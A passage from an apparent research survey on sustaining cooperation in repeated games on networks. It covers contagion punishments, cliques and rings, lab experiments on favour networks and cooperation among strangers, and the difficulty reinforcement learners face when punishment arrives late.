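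But Carla learns that something is wrong only when Ben next meets her and shirks. If Ana meets Carla before then, she can cheat her as well. Ana and Ben are equally likely to reach Carla first, so Ana's chance of doing this is one half, or 0.48 after discounting. Because she may get to cheat a second time, Ana is deterred only at stakes of up to 13.2. The triangle still helps, but only about a third as much as it would if everyone saw everything.

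Ali and Miller use "viscosity" to mean the discounted probability that an agent who has cheated one partner will cheat another before the news arrives. Their formulas give the following results when the future is worth ten meetings.

| Network | Viscosity | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners, no ring | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Ring of nine | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| Ring of four | 0.70 | 11.3 |
| Triangle | 0.48 | 13.2 |
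| Clique of four | 0.40 | 16.2 |

In the favour game, an agent who refuses a favour loses as much in a ring of nine agents as in a network made of triangles. But in the ring, news of Ana's refusal has to pass through seven more meetings before it reaches her other partner, and she will almost certainly have cheated that partner by then. The ring of nine therefore supports barely more cooperation than two agents could manage alone. If the network has no ring, the news never reaches her other partner, and having a second partner supports no extra cooperation.

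The main result is that if no agent may have more than d partners, separate cliques of d + 1 agents, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, support the most cooperation. In a clique, all the agents who could warn Carla are linked to Ben and to one another, so they hear as early as possible. In any other network with the same limit, the news takes longer on some routes. The 2013 draft breaks off partway through the proof of this step, though Nava's survey reports the result as established. The result covers only equilibria in which each pair keeps its stakes constant or draws them from a fixed distribution, for as long as nobody departs from the agreed play.

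Balmaceda and Escobar (2013) also find that cliques help sustain cooperation, in a trust game where information travels through the network. They argue that members of a clique have some common knowledge of what has happened, which helps them coordinate punishment.

These results seem to contradict the favour game, where the complete network of four failed at a cost for which a triangle held, mostly because the models differ in what agents may do after a defection. Jackson and colleagues let agents keep whatever smaller network still works, which ruins the threat of spreading punishment, while Ali and Miller do not. In Ali and Miller's triangle, Ben and Carla could respond to Ana's cheating by lowering their stakes from 13.2 to 10, which they can sustain without her. The equilibrium prevents this by treating any proposal of different stakes as a defection. If Ben and Carla could talk, they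 would have good reason to agree on 10 and perhaps to shut Ana out, though whether Carla can trust what Ben reports is a separate question.

As long as the stakes stay at 13.2, though, Ben has a reason to pass the punishment on. Shirking today brings him 14.2 times the stakes, while working with Carla forever is worth at most 11 times the stakes, counting today's meeting, so he does not need to know whether she has already heard. Ali and Miller prove that this holds in any clique, whatever an agent believes about the others, if the stakes are as high as they can be without tempting anyone to cheat first. Nava traces the argument to Ellison. Raising the stakes until Ana is only just deterred affects Ben the same way as shortening the punishment did among strangers.

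### Defections that come back round the ring

Ali and Miller's agents can shirk on one partner while working with another. But many real choices, such as whether a shop cuts its prices, affect all of an agent's neighbours alike. *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014) studies agents who take a single action towards all their neighbours in each round. These agents know who their neighbours are but not how the rest of the network is connected.

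In this setting, punishing one neighbour means defecting on all the others too, and they may retaliate. With grim trigger, an agent with many partners would rather overlook one defection than destroy cooperation with everyone else. Milder punishments avoid this problem, but on a ring they can keep passing from neighbour to neighbour.

Suppose each agent in the ring of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan answers a defection with one of its own. Ana defects by mistake in round 1. Ben and Dan answer in round 2, and their defections also hit Carla from both sides. She answers both in round 3, and the defections end. If Dan does not defect in round 2, however, the defection travels in only one direction, and no defection comes the other way to meet it. The table shows who defects in each round.

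| Round | Everyone answers | Dan misses his turn and they forget it | Dan misses his turn and they keep count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| 2 | Ben, Dan | Ben | Ben |
| 3 | Carla | Carla | Ana, Carla, Dan |
| 4 | Nobody | Dan | Ben, Dan |
| 5 | Nobody | Ana | Carla |
| 6 | Nobody | Ben, and so on forever | Nobody |

The last column follows Nava and Piccione's strategy for agents who care only about their long-run average payoff. Each pair keeps count of how many defections each owes the other, and an agent defects as long as it owes any. Failing to defect when one is due adds one to both counts. The strategy sends a second wave of defections round the ring in the opposite direction, and the two waves cancel. By the end, each of the four agents has defected twice. Nava and Piccione prove that on any network, after any finite history of mistakes, this balanced retaliation dies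 out.

Keeping such accounts is not always worthwhile for agents who discount the future. If one of a hub's many partners defects a hundred times and the hub fails to respond, the hub would then have to defect on everyone for a hundred rounds. The longer the history, the more patient the hub must be. Nava and Piccione therefore cap the number of defections an agent can owe a neighbour at two. But with a cap, the waves are no longer guaranteed to cancel, and an agent may have to work out when a defection already spreading will reach it from the other side.

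One solution is to assume that when a neighbour defects unexpectedly, the agent believes this neighbour has no other neighbours, so the defection cannot spread and return. The theory permits this belief as long as the agents initially gave every possible network some probability, because equilibrium puts few limits on what an agent may conclude from an event that should never have happened.

On an actual ring, the defections may keep circulating even though every agent believes they will stop within two rounds. Nava and Piccione acknowledge that the network may not be stable even if the agents believe it is. No matter how often a defection returned, an agent would attribute it to a new mistake by an isolated neighbour. This is mathematically consistent, but it is hard to imagine an agent that learns from experience reasoning this way.

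If the agents know that the network has no rings, the difficulty disappears, because defections stop spreading when they reach the ends of the branches. The same strategy then restores cooperation in at most three times as many rounds as there are agents. The favour game and the triangle of partnerships depend on rings, but Nava and Piccione's agents are patient enough for a neighbour's own retaliation to deter them. In their model, a ring only lets defections travel back to where they started.

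### What an agent has to know or believe

| Model | What the agent sees | What it must foresee to be deterred | Why it passes the punishment on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour game | The whole network and every move | Which links will survive its refusal | Its remaining links no longer repay a favour |
| Kandori | Its own meetings, without identities | How fast defection will spread | It believes that slowing the spread is not worth the cost |
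| Ellison | The same, plus the public signal | The same, and how long the punishment will last | The punishment is mild enough, whatever it believes |
| Ali and Miller | The network, and its own partnerships | How soon its other partners will hear | At these stakes shirking pays, whatever it believes |
| Nava and Piccione | Its neighbours and their actions | That its neighbours will retaliate | It believes the defection will not come back |

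To follow the contagion rule, an agent only needs to remember whether it has encountered a defection. It needs to know far more to see that following the rule is in its interest, and two situations that look identical to the agent may call for opposite actions.

In the earlier example of four strangers with the weaker temptation, a δ of 0.95 and no signal, Ben meets his first defection in round 2. If his partner has just started defecting, two agents are now defecting, and Ben gains by cooperating a little longer. If Ana started in round 1, the defection has just reached all four, and he should defect because no cooperation is left to protect. He sees the same thing in both cases, so his choice depends on how likely he thinks each history is.

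In the favour game, an agent left with one link has no reason to do a favour, whatever has happened elsewhere in the network, because the benefit of keeping that link is too small to justify one.

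## What an agent must work out, and how people fared

Before Ana refuses Ben, she has to predict where the cascade will stop. Gallo and colleagues devised the cognitive complexity number to measure how hard that prediction is, and had 225 students play on networks with different complexity numbers.

### Counting the places where a cascade could stop

A network with no links has a complexity number of 0. Any other stable (renegotiation-proof) network has a number one higher than that of the largest stable network inside it. This is because Ana must first identify the largest network that could survive, then the largest that could survive inside that one, and so on until nothing is left.

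Suppose, as in most of the examples so far, that an agent does a favour only if at least two links are at stake. A ring that loses a link collapses, so the only stable network inside it is the empty one, and the ring's number is 1. Two triangles that share an agent contain a single triangle, which is stable and has a number of 1, so their number is 2. Three triangles that share an agent contain the pair, so their number is 3.

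Under this assumption, rings are the only networks with a number of 1. The proof is short:

1. In a stable network, every agent that has any links has at least two.
2. Start at one of these agents and move from link to link, never going straight back along the link just used. There is always a way on, and because the number of agents is finite, the path must eventually return to an agent it has already passed. The network therefore contains a ring.
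3. A ring is stable by itself. A stable network that contains a ring and anything more therefore has a number of at least 2.
4. A ring has no smaller ring inside it, so its own number is 1.

The result fails if three links must be at stake, because each member of a ring has only two. In that case, the complete network of four has a number of 1. Gallo and colleagues know of no simple description of the other networks with that number, and they warn that people may find even these networks hard to understand.

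The number counts stable networks, not the steps in a cascade. It is 1 for a ring of nine, where a refusal leads to eight further losses, and 4 for the earlier quilt of four triangles, where a refusal leads to only two.

Ana can do this calculation more quickly by deleting the link she would lose, then removing every agent left with fewer than two links, and repeating the removal until no such agents remain. Any stable network that survives must lie within what is left. If Ana has lost two links by then, she knows that refusing does not pay and can stop. In a quilt whose triangles all share one agent, this takes no longer than in a single triangle, because the removals never reach the other triangles. The method does not settle every case. In the complete network of four, it removes nobody because everyone still has at least two links after a refusal, so Ana has to look further. The same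 happens after a refusal in the central triangle of the quilt of four, where the outer triangles keep every agent at two links or more. But the method works for every ring and for the quilts that Gallo and colleagues tested, so an agent using it would have no particular trouble with them.

### How hard equilibria are to compute in general

Computer scientists have studied how long it takes to find an equilibrium of any repeated game. The folk theorem suggests this should be easy. Roughly, it states that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax value, the most a player can guarantee itself when all the others try to keep its payoff down. To construct an equilibrium, one picks such an outcome and threatens anyone who departs from it with the harshest punishment available.

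This works for two players, and Littman and Stone used the idea to design an algorithm in 2005, as Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) recount in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. With three players, two must punish the third together. The harshest punishment may require them to coordinate random moves so that the third player cannot predict them. If they cannot coordinate secretly, the problem becomes much harder.

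Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that no fast algorithm can find even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game unless every problem in a class called PPAD has a fast algorithm. They showed that the task is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game played once, which earlier work had shown to be among the hardest problems in PPAD.

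Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but dispute what it implies. They argue that if computing power is limited, it should also be limited for a would-be defector. Their players can run only reasonably fast programs, but can remember earlier calculations and use encryption. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves until somebody departs from it. The others then send one another encrypted messages through their moves to agree on a secret random number, which they use to coordinate the punishment. The defector sees every move but can't break the code. With these changes, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium quickly, including in games on networks where each player's payoff depends on a limited number of neighbours.

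That solution may still rely on threats the punishers would rather not carry out. In a second version, Halpern and colleagues therefore shorten the punishment so that it is worth carrying out. They also have the players change their encryption keys often, so nobody could gain much by knowing one.

*Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that algorithms can often solve games with three or more players quickly, so the theoretical hardness need not be an obstacle in practice either.

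Little of this applies directly to the favour game. The hardness result covers games with arbitrary payoffs, in which finding any equilibrium may be difficult. The favour game has an obvious equilibrium in which everyone always refuses, since nobody can then gain by doing a favour. Its punishments are also simple, because an agent just stops doing favours and needs no secret random moves. Deciding whether a given network is stable does take work. The procedure of Jackson and colleagues always gives the answer, but the number of smaller networks it may have to examine doubles with each additional link. The theorem about three-player games does not show whether a faster procedure exists.

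Borgs and colleagues point out that it does have a consequence for agents that learn. In general games with three or more players, no fast learning rule can always be the best reply to itself, so an agent may do better with a different rule if everyone else uses that one. This too applies to games in general, and a particular learning rule could still do well in the favour game.

### The experiment

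Gallo and colleagues recruited participants at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The computer assigned each participant a position in a network and called on them one at a time, in random order. When called, a participant could delete one of their own links or keep them all. Everyone had a turn before anyone had another. Participants saw the network as it stood on their turn, but not what each of the others had done. The game ended when everyone in succession had declined to delete a link, or when no links were left.

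Participants received two kinds of payment instead of a stream of favours. Deleting a link earned 110 points, representing what a person would save by refusing a favour. Each link that survived to the end earned 100 points for each of the two people it joined. Deleting one link and losing two therefore left a participant with 110 points instead of 200, though a lucky participant could earn 110 twice by deleting the second link before someone else did.

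The researchers used eleven networks, five of them unstable. These were the six stable ones:

| Network | Agents | Links | Complexity number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ring of four | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ring of five | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Two triangles sharing an agent | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Two rings of four sharing an agent | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Three triangles sharing an agent | 7 | 9 | 3 |

In the first phase, most participants played once on each of two networks, with new partners each time. They then practised on all eleven networks against computer players. The computer players never deleted a link from a stable network, but once a network became unstable, they deleted whatever links equilibrium play required. The researchers told participants that the computer players would maximise their own points and expect everyone else to do the same. So anyone who deleted a link in a ring could watch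 the rest of the ring collapse. In the second phase, participants played three more games with one another on the networks they had seen in the first.

Gallo and colleagues estimated how a participant's odds of deleting a link depended on the type of network they faced. The table gives the estimates relative to unstable networks. An estimate of −1.285 means the odds of deleting a link were 0.28 times those in unstable networks. The percentages are approximate shares of decisions that deleted a link, calculated from the estimates and how well the regressions fit.

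| Network at the time of the decision | Estimate before practice | Estimate after practice | Deleted before | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | – | – | 74% | 78% |
| Any stable network | −0.135 | −1.285 | 71% | 49% |
| Triangle | −0.569 | −1.538 | 61% | 43% |
| Ring of four or five | −0.220 | −1.723 | 69% | 38% |
| Two or three triangles | 0.506 | −0.238 | 82% | 73% |

Before participants had practice, a network's stability made no significant difference to whether they deleted links, but selfishness did predict deletion. At the start of the session, the researchers had asked each participant to divide some money with a stranger. Those who kept all of it were more likely to delete links in the first phase (estimate 0.453). In the second phase, the estimate was practically zero (−0.008).

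After practice, participants were much less likely to delete a link if the network was stable, and rings of all three sizes did well. Quilts of two or three triangles did not do detectably better than unstable networks. This contradicts the prediction that people would cooperate more in quilts because the damage there stays local, but it matches what Gallo and colleagues expected if people have trouble seeing where a cascade will end.

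### What the practice may have taught

Even among the rings, most networks probably collapsed. If participants in a triangle deleted a link in 43% of decisions and each decision were independent, fewer than one triangle in five would survive all three participants' decisions. For a ring of four, the survival rate would be about one in seven. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because some people delete far more readily than others.

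The networks also seem to have collapsed often. Participants played one another on eight networks, six of them stable at the start, yet made only 367 of their 1,501 decisions while the network was stable. Most of the other decisions must have come after somebody had deleted a link, so the comparison between stable and unstable networks is largely between intact networks and ones already falling apart. The high rate of deletion in the unstable networks is evidence that people will continue a cascade once it has started, at least when they earn 110 points for doing so.

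People may have deleted links in stable networks because they misunderstood the consequences or because they expected others to delete first. The results fit the second explanation poorly. In a triangle, keeping both links earns 200 if the other two participants do the same, and deleting one earns 110. Ignoring the chance of deleting twice, a participant should keep both links only if the triangle is at least 55% likely to survive. A participant in a triangle depends on two others, as does an outer agent in a quilt, while a participant in a ring of five depends on four. Distrust should therefore have hurt the larger rings most, but they did as well as the triangle, and the quilts did badly.

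The practice games also suggest misunderstanding. In the second phase, participants deleted links from stable networks about as often as they had against the computer players, which they had no reason to distrust. Gallo and colleagues conclude that altruism and doubts about other people's ability mattered little by then. That is plausible, but their test only failed to detect a difference.

The cause of people's improvement between the phases is much less clear. Everyone had the practice, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of playing more games. The practice also combined several things that could have helped. Participants tried out every network, saw the results of their choices, and heard an explanation of how a player who maximises points would behave. A group that only played more games against people, and another that only received the explanation, would have helped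 to separate these effects.

Changes in who played together may also have mattered. For the last game of the second phase, the researchers grouped participants with others who had earned similar amounts in practice, and told them so. People who understood the game then probably had partners who did too.

The practice may also have prepared participants better for rings than for quilts. Each participant practised from a position with the most links in the network. All the positions in a ring are alike, so everyone practised exactly the decision they would face later. In a quilt, they practised as the shared agent in the middle, which has four links in the smaller quilt and six in the larger one. But four of the five positions in the smaller quilt and six of the seven in the larger one are on the outside and have only two links.

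Besides their complexity number, rings differ from the other stable networks in having fewer links and, on average, fewer agents. Only one network, the two rings of four, can be used to test whether people have trouble with complexity in general or with quilts of triangles in particular, and it accounts for just 23 decisions. The quilts also had the highest deletion rates before practice, and people improved on them afterwards. They improved less than on the larger rings, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that people learned less on the quilts.

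The experiment allows a fairer comparison, because fifty of the participants played on both the ring of five and the two triangles, which have the same number of agents and differ by only one link. Comparing only these games would hold the people and group size constant, but the published estimates pool them with games on other networks.

### Contagion among strangers in the laboratory

The students in Singapore could see the whole network. In experiments on contagion, participants knew only what had happened to them, and the results look contradictory.

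Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran 28 sessions with 344 students in Pittsburgh. Two players earned 20 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 30 cents and the other got nothing. Apart from the units, these are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used throughout this account. After each round, there was a 90% chance of another. In some sessions, each student kept the same partner for a whole game. In others, the computer drew new anonymous partners every round from a group of six or fourteen. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion could sustain full cooperation with these payoffs in groups of up to 30.

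In the first round, students in groups of fourteen cooperated at similar rates under both arrangements, 48% with fixed partners and 43% with changing partners. With experience, cooperation between fixed partners rose from 46% in the first half of a session to 63% in the second, while cooperation between changing partners fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. With changing partners, groups of six averaged 14.9% over the whole session, only a little better than the 7.5% in groups of fourteen. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed to changing partners partway through, cooperation dropped immediately. It rose just as quickly in groups that switched the other way.

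Many of the students would have cooperated if enough others had. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 of them how many of the other thirteen would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. A third said they would never cooperate, and the rest said eight on average. But when these students played a single round, only 26% cooperated, or between three and four out of thirteen. Most of those willing to cooperate if enough others did would therefore have found too few cooperating.

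Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation. Strangers in groups of four cooperated 59.5% of the time, and the rate rose from 55.2% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two. Their design differed in several ways that favour cooperation. The table states payoffs relative to what a player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting.

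| | Duffy and Ochs | Camera and Casari |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 6 or 14 | 4 |
| Chance of another round | 90% | 95% |
| Extra gain from defecting on a cooperator | 1 | 1/3 |
| Loss from cooperating with a defector | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cooperation among strangers | 14.9% or 7.5% | 59.5% |
| Trend with experience | Mostly falling | Rising |

Together, these differences make cooperation less rewarding, relative to defection, in Duffy and Ochs's groups of six than in Camera and Casari's groups of four. If everyone else follows the contagion rule, continuing to cooperate is worth nearly eight times as much as starting a defection in the groups of four, but just over twice as much in the groups of six, counting only what a player earns above the payoff from permanent mutual defection. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but in the groups of six a much smaller doubt that the others will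 follow the rule is enough to make defecting the better choice.

Camera and Casari tested one of the differences by running their own game in groups of fourteen, and cooperation fell to 23.6%. Group size alone thus accounts for about 36 of the 52 percentage points between their main result and Duffy and Ochs's result for groups of fourteen. The payoffs and the chance of another round could account for the rest, as could experience. Camera and Casari's groups of fourteen played only one game, while Duffy and Ochs's students played about ten and so had more time to give up on one another.

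Participants in the groups of four tended to pass the punishment on. After meeting a defection, they became 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate, and their cooperation did not recover within the next few rounds. With these payoffs, passing the punishment on is the right choice however patient an agent is, because the immediate gain always exceeds anything the agent could save by slowing the spread. Even so, about 40% of the actions did not fit the contagion rule. Camera and Casari suggest that people may have doubted whether a single defection would set off a collapse.

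Faster news alone did not raise cooperation, which stayed at 58.6% in a version of the experiment where participants saw everyone's moves but not who had made them. In principle this strengthens the threat of punishment, since all four can start punishing at once. It did not help because people reacted strongly to defections against themselves and only weakly to defections elsewhere. When the researchers also showed who had made each move, cooperation rose to 81.5%. Participants then mostly defected against those who had cheated them and kept cooperating with the others, including people they had seen cheat somebody else.

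In another version, participants could give up 5 points to take 10 from their current partner, a punishment that could not spread. Of the cooperators who met a defector, 58% did this, even though a player who cares only about points never should, because the punisher loses points and gets nothing back. Cooperation averaged 74.2%. Of those who punished, 75.5% cooperated in the next round, compared with 46.7% of those who did not. Punishing may have satisfied people who would otherwise have defected against the next stranger, though the people who chose to punish may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

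### When the punishment is certain

In *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) removed the doubt about what others would do. They placed each of 22 students in a separate population with eleven computer players that followed the contagion rule, and they explained the rule to the students. Each round, the computer randomly divided the population into either pairs or groups of six. Everyone earned 1 if the whole group cooperated, and a player always earned 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating. There was a 75% chance of another round.

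With these payoffs, contagion should deter a student from defecting in groups of six, where one defection reaches five others at once, but not in pairs, where defection spreads too slowly. The students cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 36% in pairs. In groups of six, cooperation rose from 73% in the first half of the session to 87% in the second. There was no such trend in pairs.

This was a small experiment, with one session for each group size, but the difference is large. It suggests that people can respond to the threat of contagion when they are sure that others will carry it out. The students also seem to have learned from experience, since those in groups of six had the rule from the start and still needed several games before nearly all of them cooperated.

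It is harder to tell what the students learned from, because in the larger groups defecting was a mistake and its consequences also arrived quickly enough to make that obvious. Duffy and Xie did not test a slow contagion in which defecting was still a mistake. In that case, a student might defect several times at a profit before meeting the first computer player that defected in return.

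## What a learning agent experiences when it defects

A reinforcement learner on a ring may face the case that Duffy and Xie left out, where refusing a favour is a mistake but the evidence arrives late. In the earlier ring of four, Ana is linked to Ben and Dan, and Carla is opposite her. A favour still takes 110 from the giver and brings the receiver 210, each agent has a 1% chance per period of asking each of its partners, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a link is worth 100. Ana knows none of this and sees only how many links she has and her payoff each period.

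Ben asks for a favour and Ana, who is exploring, refuses. She gets 0 instead of −110, and her link with Ben disappears. Dan still has two links, so he helps when Ana next asks him, and she gains 210. Out of Ana's sight, Carla asks Ben, who refuses because Carla is his only remaining link. Later Dan asks Carla, and she refuses for the same reason. When Ana asks Dan again, he refuses too. If she has kept helping him in the meantime, her second loss comes an average of 300 periods after she refused Ben, and from somebody she has never refused.

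### An easy lesson and a hard one

An agent with one link does best to refuse a favour, because doing it would reduce the agent's payoff by more than the link is worth. The agent can learn this without foresight, since refusing also gives the higher immediate payoff.

With two links, the agent still saves 110 by refusing, but now it should help, only because of what would happen later to its other link if it refused. That link is not involved in the request, and the immediate payoff does not include this later effect.

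An agent that has learned only the easy lesson will keep a cascade going, but it must learn the hard one to avoid starting it. Agents on a ring who cared only about the present would pass on every punishment and would also refuse the first request. Before they had practised, participants in Gallo and colleagues' study behaved rather like this, deleting links about as often in stable networks as in unstable ones.

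### How late and how uncertain the second loss can be

The hard lesson is true only if the second loss comes soon enough and is likely enough. A rough condition follows from the quantities in the favour game. It is simple arithmetic rather than a published theorem. Suppose Ana has two links and refuses a favour:

1. She saves c immediately.
2. She loses the link with the agent she refused, worth b.
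3. With probability q, her other link works normally for D more periods and then ends. What it would have brought her after that is worth b at that point, or δ^D · b today.

Refusing therefore costs her b + qδ^D · b on average, so it can deter her only if

c < b(1 + qδ^D)

If the second loss is immediate and certain, the right-hand side is 2b, as in the favour game. If it never comes, the right-hand side is b, and Ana has no more reason to help than if she had only one partner. The table shows the highest cost of a favour at which refusal can still deter her, for b = 100 and δ = 0.9.

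| Delay D in periods | Certain second loss (q = 1) | Even chance of it (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 150 |
| 6 | 153 | 127 |
| 7 | 148 | 124 |
| 21 | 110.9 | 105.5 |
| 22 | 109.8 | 104.9 |

If a favour costs 110 and the second loss is certain, that loss can come up to 21 periods later. If a favour costs 150, the limit is 6 periods, and the probability of the second loss must be above one half even with no delay. The limits are longer for more patient agents. With δ = 0.99 and b still at 100, they are 229 and 68 periods.

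The probability q should include only losses that the refusal causes. If Dan would have dropped Ana anyway, losing him gives her no reason to help Ben.

This makes longer rings harder to learn, although every ring has a cognitive complexity number of 1. A calculating agent only has to see that nothing will survive. A learner has to wait for the refusals to travel all the way round. Suppose each one takes three periods and all are certain:

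| Agents in the ring | Further refusals before Ana's second link ends | Delay | Highest cost that can deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 153 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 139 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 128 |
| 9 | 8 | 24 | 108 |

Reliability also falls with length. If each agent has a 90% chance of passing the punishment on, q is 0.81 in the triangle but 0.43 in the ring of nine. Beyond some length, refusing is the better choice, so the agent no longer has a hard lesson to learn.

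The experiment in Singapore could not have shown this. Participants received their points at the end of a short game, so a late loss mattered as much as an early one, and the rings of four and five did no worse than the triangle.

### Sending an alarm instead

News can travel faster if agents pass on messages as well as refusals. *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication* concludes that, in the networks it studies, contagion is a poor way to punish because it holds back information and so delays the punishment.

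In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) work out how quickly an alarm about a defection must travel. Two players each place an agent at every one of n locations. The players might be two software vendors whose security programs run on the same servers and can share or withhold data about threats. The locations become active one at a time, in random order, and when a location becomes active, its two agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. An agent that sees a defection sends an alarm through the network, and the same player's other agents defect once the alarm reaches them.

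Let τ be the number of rounds an alarm needs to travel between the two locations that are furthest apart. Mordo and colleagues average over all the rounds in which a player might start defecting. They find that full cooperation is an equilibrium if

G ≤ (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / [(2n − τ)(τ + 1)]

Here G is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the gain from replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, G is 1, so with 100 locations the condition allows a delay of up to 28 rounds. If τ reaches n − 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition fails for any temptation, since the game may end before the alarm arrives.

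The network's shape determines whether adding locations helps sustain cooperation. On a ring where each link delays the alarm by one round, τ is about n/2, and the right-hand side stays near one third as the ring grows. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, τ grows much more slowly than n, so cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the network grows.

These results cover two players and a fixed number of rounds. The agents that pass on an alarm also belong to the same player, so they have no reason to mislead one another or keep quiet. On Ana's ring, the news reaches Dan only if Ben and Carla each find it in their own interest to refuse.

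### Refusing twice before the cascade returns

The delay condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes that Ana keeps helping Dan. Once her link to Dan is the only one she has left, she does better by refusing his next request too. If he makes that request before the cascade reaches him, she saves another 110.

Suppose all the agents see only their own links, help while they have two, and refuse once they have one. The next table uses the numbers from the start of this section to show what Ana can expect when Ben asks her for a favour. Helping lowers her payoff by 110 and keeps two links worth 200, or 198 after one period's discounting.

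| Network | Ana helps | Ana refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 88 | 70 |
| Ring of four | 88 | 93 |
| Ring of five | 88 | 101 |

Ana is deterred only on the triangle. The ring of four meets the delay condition, but the chance to refuse Dan as well adds enough to her gain that she is better off refusing Ben. If the agents were calculating and could see the whole network, cooperation would hold on all three rings. As soon as Ana refused Ben, Dan would realise that cooperation on the ring was over and stop helping her, so she would gain nothing more by refusing. Agents who watch only their own links still complete the cascade, but on a ring of four or more it arrives too late to deter anyone.

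Ali and Miller analyse the same problem in their partnerships, where Ana may cheat her second partner before the news reaches that partner. Each agent added to a ring raises her chance of doing so, but by less than half as much as the previous one did, so the first few additions account for most of the increase. They also note that if all partners met at the same moment, Ana could cheat both of hers at once, and the network would support no more cooperation than separate pairs would.

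Gallo and colleagues' experiment has a similar loophole, since a player who deleted two links earned 110 for each, compared with 100 for each if they kept both. The rules made this difficult because everyone else moved before the player could delete the second link.

Suppose Ana deletes her link with Ben in a triangle. If Ben moves next, he deletes his link with Carla, who then deletes hers with Ana. If Carla moves next, she may instead delete her link with Ben, and Ana's link with Carla then survives until Ana's next turn. If the order and Carla's choice are both random, the link survives this way one time in four, and Ana earns 137.5 on average. Gallo and colleagues knew about such cases and kept the 110 close to 100 so that these cases would not tempt participants.

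Learners are more likely to find the loophole. Deleting earns Ana more than keeping both links if her second link survives until her next turn more than 82% of the time. This could easily happen while her neighbours still delete few links. She would then collect 220 in most games, and her estimate for deleting would rise above the 200 she gets for keeping both. An experimenter could close the loophole by rewarding each agent only for its first deletion. The cascade would still spread, since each agent on a ring needs to delete only one link to pass it on.

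### Tracing a loss to its cause

Even where refusing is a mistake, Ana still has to connect the second loss with her refusal of Ben, and closeness in time can mislead her. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting gives actions shortly before a reward a stronger learning signal than earlier ones, whether or not they contributed to it. Ana may have done Dan a favour just before he refused her. A learning rule that relies on closeness in time will attribute the loss to that favour far more than to her refusal of Ben, because with δ = 0.99 a loss 300 periods later counts for only 5% of its value.

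A delay of known length is simple to correct for. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) studies agents whose actions take effect a fixed number of steps after they choose them. Ordinary Q-learning then credits each new decision with a reward that an earlier decision produced. The paper's version stores each decision and updates its value only after the fixed delay, when the matching reward arrives. In a task where two agents must pass through a narrow corridor, this let them learn as fast as they did without the delay. Ana can't use this method because the delay on her ring depends on who happens to ask whom and on how the others respond.

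She can avoid most of the difficulty by learning the value of having one link. Suppose her Q-table has separate entries for having two links, one link and none. The update then bases the value of refusing Ben on her estimate for having one link. Each time her remaining link stops yielding rewards, that estimate falls, and her estimate for refusing falls with it. She doesn't need to remember how she came to have only one link. In the triangle, a single remaining link is truly worth 70, and she will help Ben once she has learned that it is worth less than about 89.

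What she learns depends on which situations her table distinguishes. With a separate table for each partner, she would find that no single link is worth a favour and would refuse everyone. A table based on how many links she has is better, but it still doesn't distinguish an intact ring from one that has broken where she can't see. If cascades are common, her estimate for two links will average over both cases, making helping look less worthwhile than it is on an intact ring.

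Seeing the whole network would remove the confusion but give her much more to learn. A ring of nine has 512 possible combinations of surviving links, while she can have only two, one or no links of her own. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in reinforcement learning, in which too little information leads to poor choices and too much can exceed what a learner can remember and learn.

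Other research on delayed rewards offers limited help. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews methods that turn one late reward into a series of earlier signals, or estimate how much each agent contributed to it. But according to *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025), credit-assignment methods generally assume that the interactions between agents stay the same throughout an episode. A cascade changes those interactions. Sintes and colleagues found very few theoretical results on delays with several learning agents. Their own results apply to agents who all receive the same reward, whereas Ana gains and Ben loses when she refuses him.

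### Neighbours who have not learned to punish

In the examples so far, Ana's neighbours already knew when to help and when to refuse. If all the agents start learning together, none of them knows this at first.

Suppose Ana is in a triangle and her untrained neighbours help whatever happens. If she refuses to help Ben, no cascade follows, so she loses only one link. Refusing therefore leaves her better off than helping, and she learns to refuse.

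Now suppose they refuse half of all requests at random. Ana's links will soon end whatever she does, so her best policy is to refuse every request and collect what favours she can. A link is then worth only about 42 to her, less than the 110 she would give up to keep it, so she again correctly learns to refuse. Ben and Carla learn the same from her, and as they refuse more often, links lose their remaining value.

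In both cases q is zero, because Ana's refusal doesn't affect what happens to her second link. She can learn to help only if her neighbours help while they have two links and refuse when they have one. But they have no reason to learn to help until their own neighbours behave this way. Everyone will probably end up always refusing. This is also an equilibrium, so no agent would learn to behave differently while the others keep refusing.

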